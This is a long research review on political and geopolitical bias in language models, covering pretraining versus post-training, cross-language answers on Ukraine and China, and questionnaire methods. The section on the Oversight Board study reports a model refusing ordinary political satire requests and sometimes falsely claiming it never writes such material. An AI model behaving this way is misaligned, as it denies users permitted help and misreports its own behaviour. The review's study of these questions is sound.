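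Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive and pointed out that a lean from pretraining might become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning itself was politically neutral. The invented valley shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model prefers Norland 80% of the time when it treats the text as a question, but it does so in only 30% of cases and otherwise picks at random. It will choose Norland

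0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.36. Now suppose neutral training makes it answer every question properly. It will choose Norland 80% of the time, and its log-odds will rise to 1.39. Post-training will seem to have nearly quadrupled a preference that was there all along.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, measured how much base models' answers change when details that shouldn't matter are varied. They used questions from the European Values Study, a large opinion survey, each with five possible answers that mostly ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They tested each question with 120 orders of answers, three prompt endings and two kinds of answer label, in eight languages, for a total of 5,760 versions per question.

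On the ten questions that every model received, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave its most common answer 28% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The post-trained version gave its most common answer 63% of the time. The base model was mostly responding to the order of the options. Labat and colleagues measured this using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Complete uncertainty among five answers is 2.32 bits. Knowing the order of the options reduced uncertainty about the base model's answer by 0.93 bits, while knowing the language reduced it by 0.015 bits.

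Bladon and Bent cancelled the effect of order by averaging, but averaging can't recover a preference that never appeared in the model's output. A diluted preference might therefore explain why Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Yi were all slightly against China before post-training and more strongly against it afterwards, but it can't easily explain why Qwen's preference reversed.

Labat and colleagues tested the same Qwen model, and their results support the contrast that Bladon and Bent found. The base version gave its most common answer 36% of the time and the assistant version 42%. With the five options merged into agree, neutral and disagree, the figures were 66% and 64%, so the base model was about as consistent as the assistant. Inconsistency could have hidden a preference as strong as 2.91 only if the base model had answered almost every question at random. But the survey asked about work,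 family and the environment, and a model that is consistent on those topics may be less consistent on airspace violations.

Letting base models write freely avoids some of these problems. In a follow-up study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) asked models for policy recommendations and commentary on public figures. He compared their vocabulary with phrases that Democrats and Republicans favour in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget". He also had a language model rate the political leaning of the recommendations and the warmth of the comments about 290 people.

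The base models leaned slightly left on all three measures, but less than the assistants did. On questionnaires they again looked centrist. Ceron and colleagues similarly found that the Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as the assistant, but less strongly. Base models therefore probably have political tendencies that questionnaires often miss. It is harder to say how weak those tendencies are, because rambling or incoherent text makes them look weaker on these measures too.

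### Predicting the words of political parties

Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity on real political texts instead of asking the models questions. Their principle was that a fair model should predict every party's texts equally well. They compared the base and post-trained versions of five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The texts came from party manifestos, national parliaments and the European Parliament, and covered 37 languages.

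Long texts are easier to predict per character because the model has more context. The researchers therefore sampled the manifestos and national debates so that each party's texts had a similar spread of lengths.

To combine results from different countries, they grouped parties into five families and ranked the families in each of ten languages. The family whose manifestos were easiest to predict got 4 points and the hardest got 0. A model that treated all five alike would give each an average of 2.0.

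| Party family | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 2.6 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Nationalist parties came last or nearly last in almost every language, both before and after post-training. Conservatives did better than both liberals and parties to the left of the social democrats, so the pattern isn't a simple preference for the left.

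Ranks don't show how large the gaps are. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, an average sentence from the Portuguese Socialist Party's manifesto carried 117 bits of information, and one from Chega, a far-right party, carried 141. More bits mean a less predictable text. After post-training, the figures were 121 and 145. Both texts became slightly harder to predict, and the gap stayed at 24 bits.

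In the European Parliament data, the perplexities of the base and post-trained versions had a correlation of 0.99 for each Llama and Qwen model and 0.97 for Gemma. This is the strongest evidence that post-training changes little, but each correlation is based on only eight political groups. The correlation can also be high when perplexity changes a lot. Gemma's perplexity on the Socialist group's speeches rose from 36.5 to 157.3, and its perplexity on the other groups' speeches rose in similar proportion.

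The European Parliament results fit less well with a penalty for nationalists. Llama 3.1 70B's base model had a perplexity of 17.7 for the Socialists and 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group that included the UK Independence Party. Its perplexity was higher for the Greens (21.0) and the Liberals (20.6), both much closer to the mainstream. The speeches date from 2009 to 2011 and the manifestos from 2018 onwards, so the two sets of results may differ partly because the parties changed.

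### Is unpredictable wording a sign of unfairness?

Perplexity is a poor measure of a model's political leaning, since a model can predict a party's slogans without favoring that party. A manifesto full of stock phrases will be easier to predict than one with local names, insults or new slogans. Small parties' manifestos may also be hard to predict because less has been written in their style.

Lerner and Yvon matched texts for length but not for subject or style, so they can't separate these explanations from a political one. Their standard of fairness would also have odd consequences. If one party writes in clichés and another with flair, a model could meet the standard only by getting worse at predicting clichés.

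Still, unequal predictability can do harm. Lerner and Yvon had previously measured how well models translate speeches from the same eight groups in the European Parliament, and found that groups whose speeches had higher perplexity tended to get worse translations. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.74 on one measure of translation quality and from −0.43 to −0.88 on another. With only eight groups, a rank correlation has to reach about −0.74 to be statistically significant, and only correlations for the Qwen models did. All the correlations were negative, however.

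If a model translates one politician's speech clumsily and another's well, a voter who reads both translations has not received equal treatment, even if the model has no bias toward either politician. Perplexity therefore seems a reasonable warning sign of unequal quality, but it doesn't show how a model will respond when asked whether immigration should fall.

### One base model, two kinds of post-training

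The two studies are compatible if pretraining makes a model familiar with some kinds of political language and gives it weak tendencies, while post-training determines which stance the assistant expresses. Post-training mainly changes how a model behaves in conversation. Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity on plain text outside any conversation, where post-training should matter least. Bladon and Bent questioned the assistants in the conversational format that post-training uses.

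If this account is right, different post-training of the same base model should lead to different stances in its answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Drifts* with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They fine-tuned copies of each on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers. During training they repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

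The choice of training examples made a large difference. On immigration, WildChat increased the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and increased support for immigration by 15 points. Most of WildChat's effect appeared in the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the models learned neutrality from ChatGPT, whose answers in WildChat often avoided taking sides.

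Bhatia and colleagues also studied preference training. It changed stances less when they used a standard set of preferred and rejected answers, probably because the two answers in each pair tended to express similar views. Even so, support for action on climate change rose by between 1 and 27 points, depending on the training method. When the researchers built pairs whose answers disagreed politically, preference training could change a model's stance substantially. The study separates the steps of post-training, which Bladon and Bent could not do, but it does not test disputes between states.

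Other experiments also show that post-training can set a model's political stance. Rozado fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens of left-wing or right-wing writing, far less text than a pretraining corpus contains, and their test scores moved to the intended side. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) moved two existing assistants left or right through preference training on a few English examples from party manifestos. The models' answers shifted almost as much in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English.

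The claim that pretraining supplies only weak tendencies is the less well supported half of the account. Experiments in which researchers deliberately push a model in one direction show what post-training can do, but they don't establish its usual effect. The effects of pretraining can also survive later training. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, copies of Llama 2 trained on different Chinese texts still gave different answers after identical, though light, instruction training.

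The relative influence of pre-training and post-training may also vary by topic. Labat and colleagues examined the seven most consistent models, all of them post-trained. Every one rejected the idea that men have more right to scarce jobs than women, whatever the language. But their answers often changed with the language when the question was whether work should come before leisure or whether adult children must care for sick parents. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach firm positions on matters such as discrimination, where developers worry about harm, while answers on other matters still depend on what the model learned earlier. They did not test this directly. If they are right, a developer who trains for balance on abortion may not change a model's answers on border disputes.

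Olmo 3 would allow a more direct test because its training stages are openly published. Bladon and Bent name models of this kind as the obvious next step. Researchers could run the country scenarios on every version, see at which stage preferences appear, and then search that stage's data for a cause. They could also measure the log-odds between matched sentences, such as "Crimea belongs to Ukraine" and "Crimea belongs to Russia", both in a plain news article and in an assistant's reply. If post-training changed the log-odds much more in the reply than in the article, that would be good evidence that it alters which account a model gives but leaves its familiarity with both largely intact.

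## Asking about international disputes in different languages

The experiments described so far changed a model's training or compared stages of that training, but most people use only the finished assistant, and many write to it in a language other than English. To see what answers those people get, researchers ask one model the same question about a dispute in several languages. A change in stance caused only by the change in language is a prompt language effect. A stance that stays the same in every language matters just as much, because a model that learned one account of a war from English text might repeat it in Hindi and Swahili.

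Anthropic researchers made an early attempt in 2023. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues gave a model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the people who speak the language. Language had a clearer effect on territorial claims. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch found in 2024 that models tended to favour the claims of the country whose language the user wrote in, as Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) recount in *We're Cooked!*

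### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

A much broader test concerns the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war. The statements form ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian statement on a topic such as sanctions or Crimea. On responsibility for the war, for example, one statement blames NATO's expansion and the other blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. In September 2026, each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which makes

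3 × 112 × 20 × 10 = 67,200 ratings

For each language, Chupilkin calculated a balance score:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

Suppose the models give the pro-Russian statements an average of 20 out of 100 in some language and the pro-Ukrainian ones 80. The balance is 20 − 80 = −60, and the negative sign means a lean towards Ukraine. Averages of 35 and 95 would also give −60, so the score doesn't change if a model's agreement with both sets of statements rises by the same amount.

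| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The balance is negative in all 112 languages, which means the ratings favour Ukraine. This lean is strongest in Ukrainian and weakest in Sango. The gap between Ukrainian and Russian is large, at 25.52 points, but the ratings in Russian still clearly favour Ukraine.

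The paper gives no separate score for English, but its country scores suggest a range. Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages. The scores run from −70.49 to −38.25, the score of the Central African Republic, which leans least towards Ukraine. Ukraine, Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland lean most. English is the only official language of several countries, so its score should fall within this range, and it should lean less towards Ukraine than Polish does. English is therefore probably not an outlier in either direction.

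A balance of 0 would not necessarily be neutral. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement defends using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, while the pro-Ukrainian one defends Ukraine's wish to join. Someone who blames both governments for the war could easily reject the first and accept the second, because invading a country is very different from applying to join an alliance. In the pair about responsibility for the war, by contrast, a person could agree fully with both statements.

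Chupilkin then compared the country scores with three measures of how each country views the war:

| Comparison | Countries | Correlation (r) | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 | 0.32 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 | 0.15 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.707 | 0.50 |

The UN measure counts a vote for Ukraine's side as 0, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote against as 1. A country's languages tend to produce answers that lean less towards Ukraine if its public likes Russia more, or if its government gives Ukraine less aid or less support in UN votes. The language scores account for half the variation in aid but only about a seventh of the variation in UN votes (last column).

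The pattern is fairly robust. It appears in all three models, and leaving out any one pair of statements barely changes the ranking of countries. Countries that share a language also share a score, which could make the evidence look stronger than it is, but the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged countries with identical languages. The correlation with public opinion is the least certain of the three. Chupilkin's interval for it, 0.441 to 0.623, accounts for variation in the statements and answers but keeps the 35 countries fixed. Treating the countries as a sample gives a wider interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.76.

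Most of the differences are also small. The average country scores −47.92 on a scale from −100 to 100, with a standard deviation of 4.72 points, so a typical user would probably not notice the difference between one country and the next. The gap between Ukrainian and Russian, however, is more than five times that standard deviation.

Chupilkin suggests that information warfare could explain the pattern, since both sides spread their accounts in many languages and those texts may enter training corpora. The scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues studied makes this plausible, but Chupilkin did not trace any answer back to a training text. The pattern could also arise without any campaign, because Poles and Malians have different histories with Russia and would write about the war differently anyway.

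### Does weak command of a language explain the scores?

A duller explanation is that models understand small languages poorly. If a model can't make sense of a statement, it may give a rating near the middle whichever side the statement favours, and the two averages will then move together. Suppose a model would score −55 in a language it understood perfectly, but understands only half the statements and gives the rest 50 out of 100. Its balance would be

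0.5 × (−55) + 0.5 × 0 = −27.5

which is almost exactly the score for Sango. Because every language leans towards Ukraine, anything that pulls scores towards zero looks like a shift towards Russia.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Besides the Central African Republic, the countries near the Russian end include Mali, the Maldives and Laos, whose languages have little text online. Chupilkin points out that Russia has military ties with several countries at that end, such as Mali and Algeria, but a model that understood Bambara badly would produce the same result for Mali. Software generated and checked the translations, and nobody independently confirmed that the statements meant the same thing in all 112 languages.

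A model's weak command of a language can't explain the results for larger languages, though. Russian is the second-largest language in Common Crawl and Mandarin is also a major language, yet both score closer to zero than Swedish, which has far fewer speakers. Answers in smaller languages such as Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian lean towards Ukraine more than those in almost any others. Aid to Ukraine also has the strongest correlation with the language scores, and most of the donors are rich countries whose languages models handle well.

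Both explanations are probably partly right. Politics, or something close to it, explains the difference between answers in Estonian and Russian, while poor comprehension may explain much of the difference between answers in Swedish and Sango. Poor comprehension is most likely to distort the UN comparison, because many of the African and Asian countries it includes have small languages and also abstained on Ukraine.

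To separate these explanations, researchers could add control pairs of statements that are unrelated to Russia and that models rate very differently in English, such as a true and a false claim about geography. If the gap between the two ratings also shrank by half in Sango, poor comprehension would be enough to explain the Sango score, but not if the gap stayed the same.

Another possibility is that models fall back on English when they have little training text in a language. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models finish stories about invented cultures in 92 languages. For three of the models, stories in southern African languages resembled one another and the English stories. If the same thing happened with opinions about Ukraine, languages with little text would score near English rather than near zero. But the stories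 weren't about real countries, so they are only weak evidence for this.

A model's score in Arabic is also a poor guide to opinion in Algeria or Iraq. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that models asked in Arabic about 14 Arabic-speaking countries gave the same answer for all 14 on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% when asked in English. Surveys show that people in these countries differ a great deal. Chupilkin's country scores are therefore best read as scores for languages.

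### The supply of English text on Crimea

The volume of state media coverage on each side does not explain the lean towards Ukraine, because most of the coverage sampled is Russian. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* collected 4,811 factual statements on ten Crimea-related topics from the two countries' English-language state media. Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99% of the statements on most topics, including the 2014 referendum and the bridge to the peninsula. Ukraine's largest shares were 21.2% on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and 17.6% on a naval clash in 2018.

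If a model's only training data on Crimea came from these outlets, most of it would give the Russian account. The models' preference for Ukraine must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely from the far larger supply of private news, reference works and official statements, or from post-training. This is consistent with the prevailing international narrative influencing models, but it's also possible that developers trained them to weigh evidence and that the evidence favours Ukraine.

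### Writing about America and China

Few users ask a chatbot to rate statements from 0 to 100. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave models writing tasks instead, such as a letter to a boss, the plot of a novel or the outline of a report. They found their subjects by grouping more than 13,000 news articles, and chose 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. With 100 writing tasks, three phrasings of each issue and two languages, this came to

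60 × 100 × 3 × 2 = 36,000 prompts

for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every text as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards the issue, or as a refusal. The following table subtracts the percentage of unfavourable texts from the percentage of favourable ones.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
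| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably about Chinese issues in Chinese than in English, and three switched from mostly unfavourable to mostly favourable. In English, even the two Chinese models wrote more critical than approving texts about Chinese issues. A Chinese developer can apparently produce a model that sounds fairly American when it writes about China in English.

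The results for American issues are less consistent. Switching to Chinese made the Chinese models more critical of the United States but the American models more favourable. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts disfavour the United States. This is true of many individual issues, such as American policy on Taiwan, but not of the American models' totals.

The sign of a score is, by itself, weak evidence of which country a text favours. The topics drawn from American news about China included cyber-espionage and censorship, which few people anywhere would praise. One of the "US issues" is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia against the United States, so a text that is favourable about it hardly favours the United States. Comparing scores for the same issue across languages or models avoids this problem.

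Lim and Röttger compared the effects of prompt language and the developer's country using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two sets of percentages differ by comparing each with their average, and it is 0 when they are identical. The average divergence was 0.0663 between English and Chinese prompts and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered slightly more overall. Language had the larger effect on many Chinese issues, including Xi Jinping's approach to governing and China's handling of COVID-19. The developer's country had the larger effect on American issues such as economic policy, influence in Latin America and the response to Houthi attacks in the Red Sea.

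In Lim and Röttger's summary, language dominates on Chinese sovereignty and human rights, while the developer's country dominates on American governance and foreign policy. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has important exceptions. Both influences are strong on the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, which are matters of human rights and sovereignty but also produced some of the widest gaps between American and Chinese models.

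An older and much smaller test found that the developer's country matters more when questions are political. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States simple questions such as "What is your country's name?" The answers mostly followed the language of the question, so a Korean model asked in Chinese might answer "China". On four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and the Japanese call Takeshima, the answers more closely followed the views of each model's home country. Only 64 questions covered the disputes, and most of the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

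Chinese makes it possible to compare a model's answers within one language, because mainland China uses simplified characters while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked models to rate countries and leaders from 1 to 5 in English and both scripts. DeepSeek's ratings differed significantly between the two scripts for almost every country and leader. It rated Xi higher than other models did, especially in simplified characters. Yet in English it rated Taiwan and Japan above every other place on the list, including China, which would be surprising if it simply repeated the Chinese government's views.

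Answers to questions about Taiwan are hard to score. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan's status, in English and traditional Chinese. It reports that 15 models were inconsistent between the languages, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect scores in both. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English. Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, so the 15 apparently include at least one model that was consistently wrong by the test's standard. That standard is open to dispute. A model is mistaken if it denies that a government in Taipei has run Taiwan since 1949, but whether Taiwan is a sovereign state is contested, and most governments don't recognise it as one.

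### Rival accounts of history

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two countries' accounts of the same event, whereas the studies described above varied the language. Their 109 events, most from the 18th century to the early 21st, include the First Opium War and the Korean War. For each event, a model read a neutral description and accounts from two of four countries (the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union). It could pick either account, call both misleading or call both equally correct.

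GPT-4o-mini chose the American account in 81% of its answers about disputes with China and 76% about disputes with the Soviet Union. GigaChat-Max, a model from Russia's Sberbank, chose the American account over the Chinese one 71% of the time and over the Soviet one 64% of the time. Qwen 2.5, from China, chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%, and most often called them equally correct. Llama 4 Maverick also often declined to choose. A Russian developer had good reason to avoid a model that prefers the American view of the Cold War, so GigaChat's answers are perhaps the best sign in this study that these preferences come partly from shared training text and not only from what developers want.

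The researchers then added a sentence telling the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American account went from 81.0% to 83.3%, and GigaChat's from 71.4% to 66.7%. Each model gave 42 answers, three for each of 14 events, so these changes amount to one answer for GPT-4o-mini and two for GigaChat. A model can't correct a preference that it treats as the unbiased answer. Telling the models to answer as Chinese patriots had a much larger effect. It pushed the Chinese share above 90% for all four, so they could clearly argue from China's side when told to.

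Naming the country behind each account also changed some results. With the countries named, GigaChat chose the American account 14.3% of the time, down from 71.4%, and called the two accounts equally correct 61.9% of the time. GigaChat seems to have favored the text of the American account more than the country's name.

The accounts may not have been equally good. The team took the events mainly from Wikipedia, used language models to write some of the accounts, and edited them. If an American account was better written or closer to the facts, choosing it wasn't political bias. For example, Soviet officials said for decades that South Korea had started the Korean War, but documents from Soviet archives later showed that the North attacked with Stalin's approval.

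### Palestine, Kashmir and the disputed islands

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of disputes. The researchers asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, 24 questions in three wordings each and recorded the majority answer. The last column shows how many models gave an opposite answer to at least one wording.

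| Dispute | Most common answer | Models giving it | Models that wavered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and the Palestinians | Palestinians | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | Ukraine | 9 of 9 | 2 |
| Aegean islands | Greece | 9 of 9 | 2 |
| Crimea | Ukraine | 8 of 9 | 1 |
| South China Sea | Against China | 8 of 9 | 1 |
| Kuril islands | Japan | 7 of 9 | 4 |
| Kashmir | India | 8 of 9 | 8 |

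The models answered consistently on Palestine and Ukraine but not on Kashmir. Eight models sided with India, but eight also changed their answer with the wording, so this is weak evidence that they are pro-Indian. Averaging over all these disputes would hide the difference between firm positions and nearly random answers.

Alali and colleagues also tried adding arguments for one or both sides, reversing the question and translating it. Translation changed the models' stances most. For disputes between countries with different languages, such as Greece and Turkey, models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used. None of these changes shifted the models' stance that Palestinians are oppressed.

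Some of the questions were slanted. In "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?", the word "their" already implies that the land is theirs, so a model that answers yes may only be accepting the premise. The questions were also usually about which side was justified, which leaves little room for the view that each side is right about something.

### Disputes inside other tasks

A model can reveal a stance without being asked for one. Gorovaia and colleagues asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate a recipe into the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming that language. Every model produced Russian at least some of the time when asked in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and every model produced Arabic when asked in Hebrew. Russian was the most common foreign language overall, and none of the Chinese models defaulted to Chinese.

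The eight models may have chosen Russian for reasons other than seeing Russia as the enemy. They also usually chose it for "neighbour", and it is both a neighbour's language and the most obvious second language in much of the former Soviet Union. The result is more worrying for users than informative about politics, because someone who wants a recipe gets a guess about their country's enemies, and most of the models rarely asked what the user meant.

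Language can also affect how a model acts in a simulated crisis, though not in any consistent direction. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play invented states and a council in a maritime dispute modelled on the one between Greece and Turkey. They played ten games in English and ten in Turkish, and a language model scored their threats and ultimatums from 0 to 1. Llama 4's score rose from 0.645 in English to 0.765 in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.480 to 0.185. GPT-4o showed no clear difference. Each model played the same role in every game. Llama played the stand-in for Greece, so its harsher tone in Turkish did not favour Turkey, and it may reflect the role as well as the model.

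### Evidence against a simple pro-Western lean

Several results show that models don't always side with the West, although their answers on Ukraine, the South China Sea and the Cold War could suggest that they do. All nine models that Alali and colleagues tested said American foreign policy is imperialist, and all nine took the Palestinian side against Israel, a close American ally.

UN voting points the same way. Zhang and colleagues told four models to act as delegates and vote on 5,602 General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2012. They compared the votes with real ones using Cohen's kappa:

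κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a country each vote yes 80% of the time and no otherwise, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of votes by chance. If they agree on 76%, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The models agreed most with delegates from Latin America and from western and central Africa. GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek agreed only slightly with the United States, which ranked 181st out of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. But three of the four models also tended to disagree with China and North Korea, and all four disagreed with East Germany, so they weren't voting with the communist bloc.

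This may be because Assembly resolutions often endorse decolonisation, development and disarmament, and a model trained to sound benevolent will tend to vote for them. The United States often votes against such resolutions because of cost or strategy. English-language text also contains a lot of criticism of Western governments, much of it by Western journalists and academics, so a model can learn the politics of that text without adopting the policies of the US State Department.

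The other evidence comes from requests for criticism. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), models were more reluctant to criticise governments in countries with restrictive speech laws than in freer ones. The requests were for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Asked five times for a flyer against each leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote one against Donald Trump and King Charles III, and always refused for Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and the king of Thailand. It sometimes falsely explained that it doesn't write such material about any political leader. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer countries and 30% of those about the restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

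It is easier to get these models to criticize Western leaders than authoritarian ones, which is the opposite of what a pro-Western slant would produce. However, the freer countries included Chile, Japan and Taiwan, so the comparison reflects differences in speech laws more than whether a country is Western. Taiwan has free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four free countries. Caution about a sensitive dispute may explain this better than any law does.

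Although the models' refusals favoured restrictive governments, when they answered yes or no they were more likely to recommend supporting freer ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, and usually cited human rights as the reason. But the models were also less likely to endorse protests against restrictive governments, often because protesting there is dangerous. A user could therefore get a poor opinion of the Saudi government and no help in criticising it. Auditors could judge these models either hostile or deferential to authoritarian rule, depending on whether they measured only stance or only help.

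The Board used only English, and a request in Thai or Arabic might get a different response. The Board also can't tell whether training text, safety training or deliberate rules caused the refusals.

### Slant or accuracy?

In Chupilkin's test, answers in every language lean towards Ukraine, as do most governments. In March 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to condemn Russia's invasion. A model's answer that matches the majority view may be slanted or correct, depending on the specific claim.

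There is a strong case that leaning towards Ukraine's claim to Crimea is accurate, because international law supports that claim. On this view, calling this lean Western bias would reward any government that objects loudly enough to a rule it finds inconvenient.

The argument for slant is that much of the dispute isn't about law. Only some of Chupilkin's statements concern borders or the use of force. Others concern what motivated the invasion, whether Western weapons have prolonged the war more than they have improved the prospects for peace, and whether a lasting peace requires limits on Ukraine's alliances. These are matters of historical judgement, prediction and policy, and people who accept that the invasion was illegal still disagree about them. A UN majority doesn't settle them either, because governments voted on the wording of resolutions, often for their own reasons. If models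 favour Ukraine as strongly on weapons as on borders, their answers on weapons go beyond what the law establishes and probably repeat the account that dominates their training text.

Both answers seem right about different statements, so researchers can't choose between them with a single balance score. They could instead score questions of law, disputed causes, and policy separately, and check whether the model's lean shrinks as the evidence gets weaker. A model that follows evidence should answer questions of law firmly and the others tentatively.

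Differences between languages are easier to judge because we don't need to know the right rating. Ukraine's legal claim to Crimea is equally strong whether someone describes it in Russian or Ukrainian. If the translations are sound, a model that rates the claim differently in the two languages must be wrong in at least one of them.

Another check is whether a model applies the same standard to different disputes, such as Kosovo and Crimea. In May 2024, 143 states backed Palestinian membership of the UN, with 9 against, including the United States and Israel. An answer that favours the Palestinian side can therefore cite the same kind of majority as one that favours Ukraine. On Taiwan, majority recognition favours Beijing, while a test such as *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* gives higher scores to models that describe who actually governs the island. Actual control is a poor argument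 for Russia's claim to Crimea. There may be good reasons to treat these cases differently, since Taiwan has governed itself for decades and Russia took Crimea by force.

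## Testing stance issue by issue with questionnaires and writing tasks

No single score describes a model's stance on international disputes, because a model can side firmly with Ukraine and still change its answer on Kashmir when someone rewords the question. The same is true of domestic politics, where a model may be balanced on taxes and one-sided on immigration. Yet the most popular tests of political leaning reduce dozens of answers to one or two numbers.

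### What questionnaires measure

The Political Compass, the questionnaire that Feng and colleagues gave to RoBERTa, has a secret scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the rule in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Of the 62 statements, 18 affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Each answer adds a fixed amount to the score it affects. Changing the answer to an economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points on a scale from −10 to 10, so a few changed answers can move a model's score substantially.

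Researchers also test models with proposals from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. Both kinds of test usually place models on the left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that put 96.3% of models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Compass, and another in which models' answers matched those of Germany's left-wing parties by more than 75%. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass by arguing that different questionnaires agree on the direction of the lean. Such agreement supports the direction, but it doesn't establish how large the lean is or whether it is the same on every topic.

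The answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Most early studies forced models to choose one of the Compass's four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models answered differently when not forced to choose, and that their answers also varied with the forcing method and the question's wording. The answers changed again when models could reply in their own words.

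Newer models' answers also change with the language and wording of the prompt. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details for each version of a model. Changing the language often changed a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One variant told the models to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter. In conversation, this raised their agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-option scale.

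The order of the options also affects the score. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets an economic score of 0 and a social score of 4.36, which looks authoritarian. The researchers cancelled this effect by reversing the options and their labels and averaging the results. But with this correction, a model that answers at random, or always picks the option in the same position, scores (0, 0), the same as a perfect centrist.

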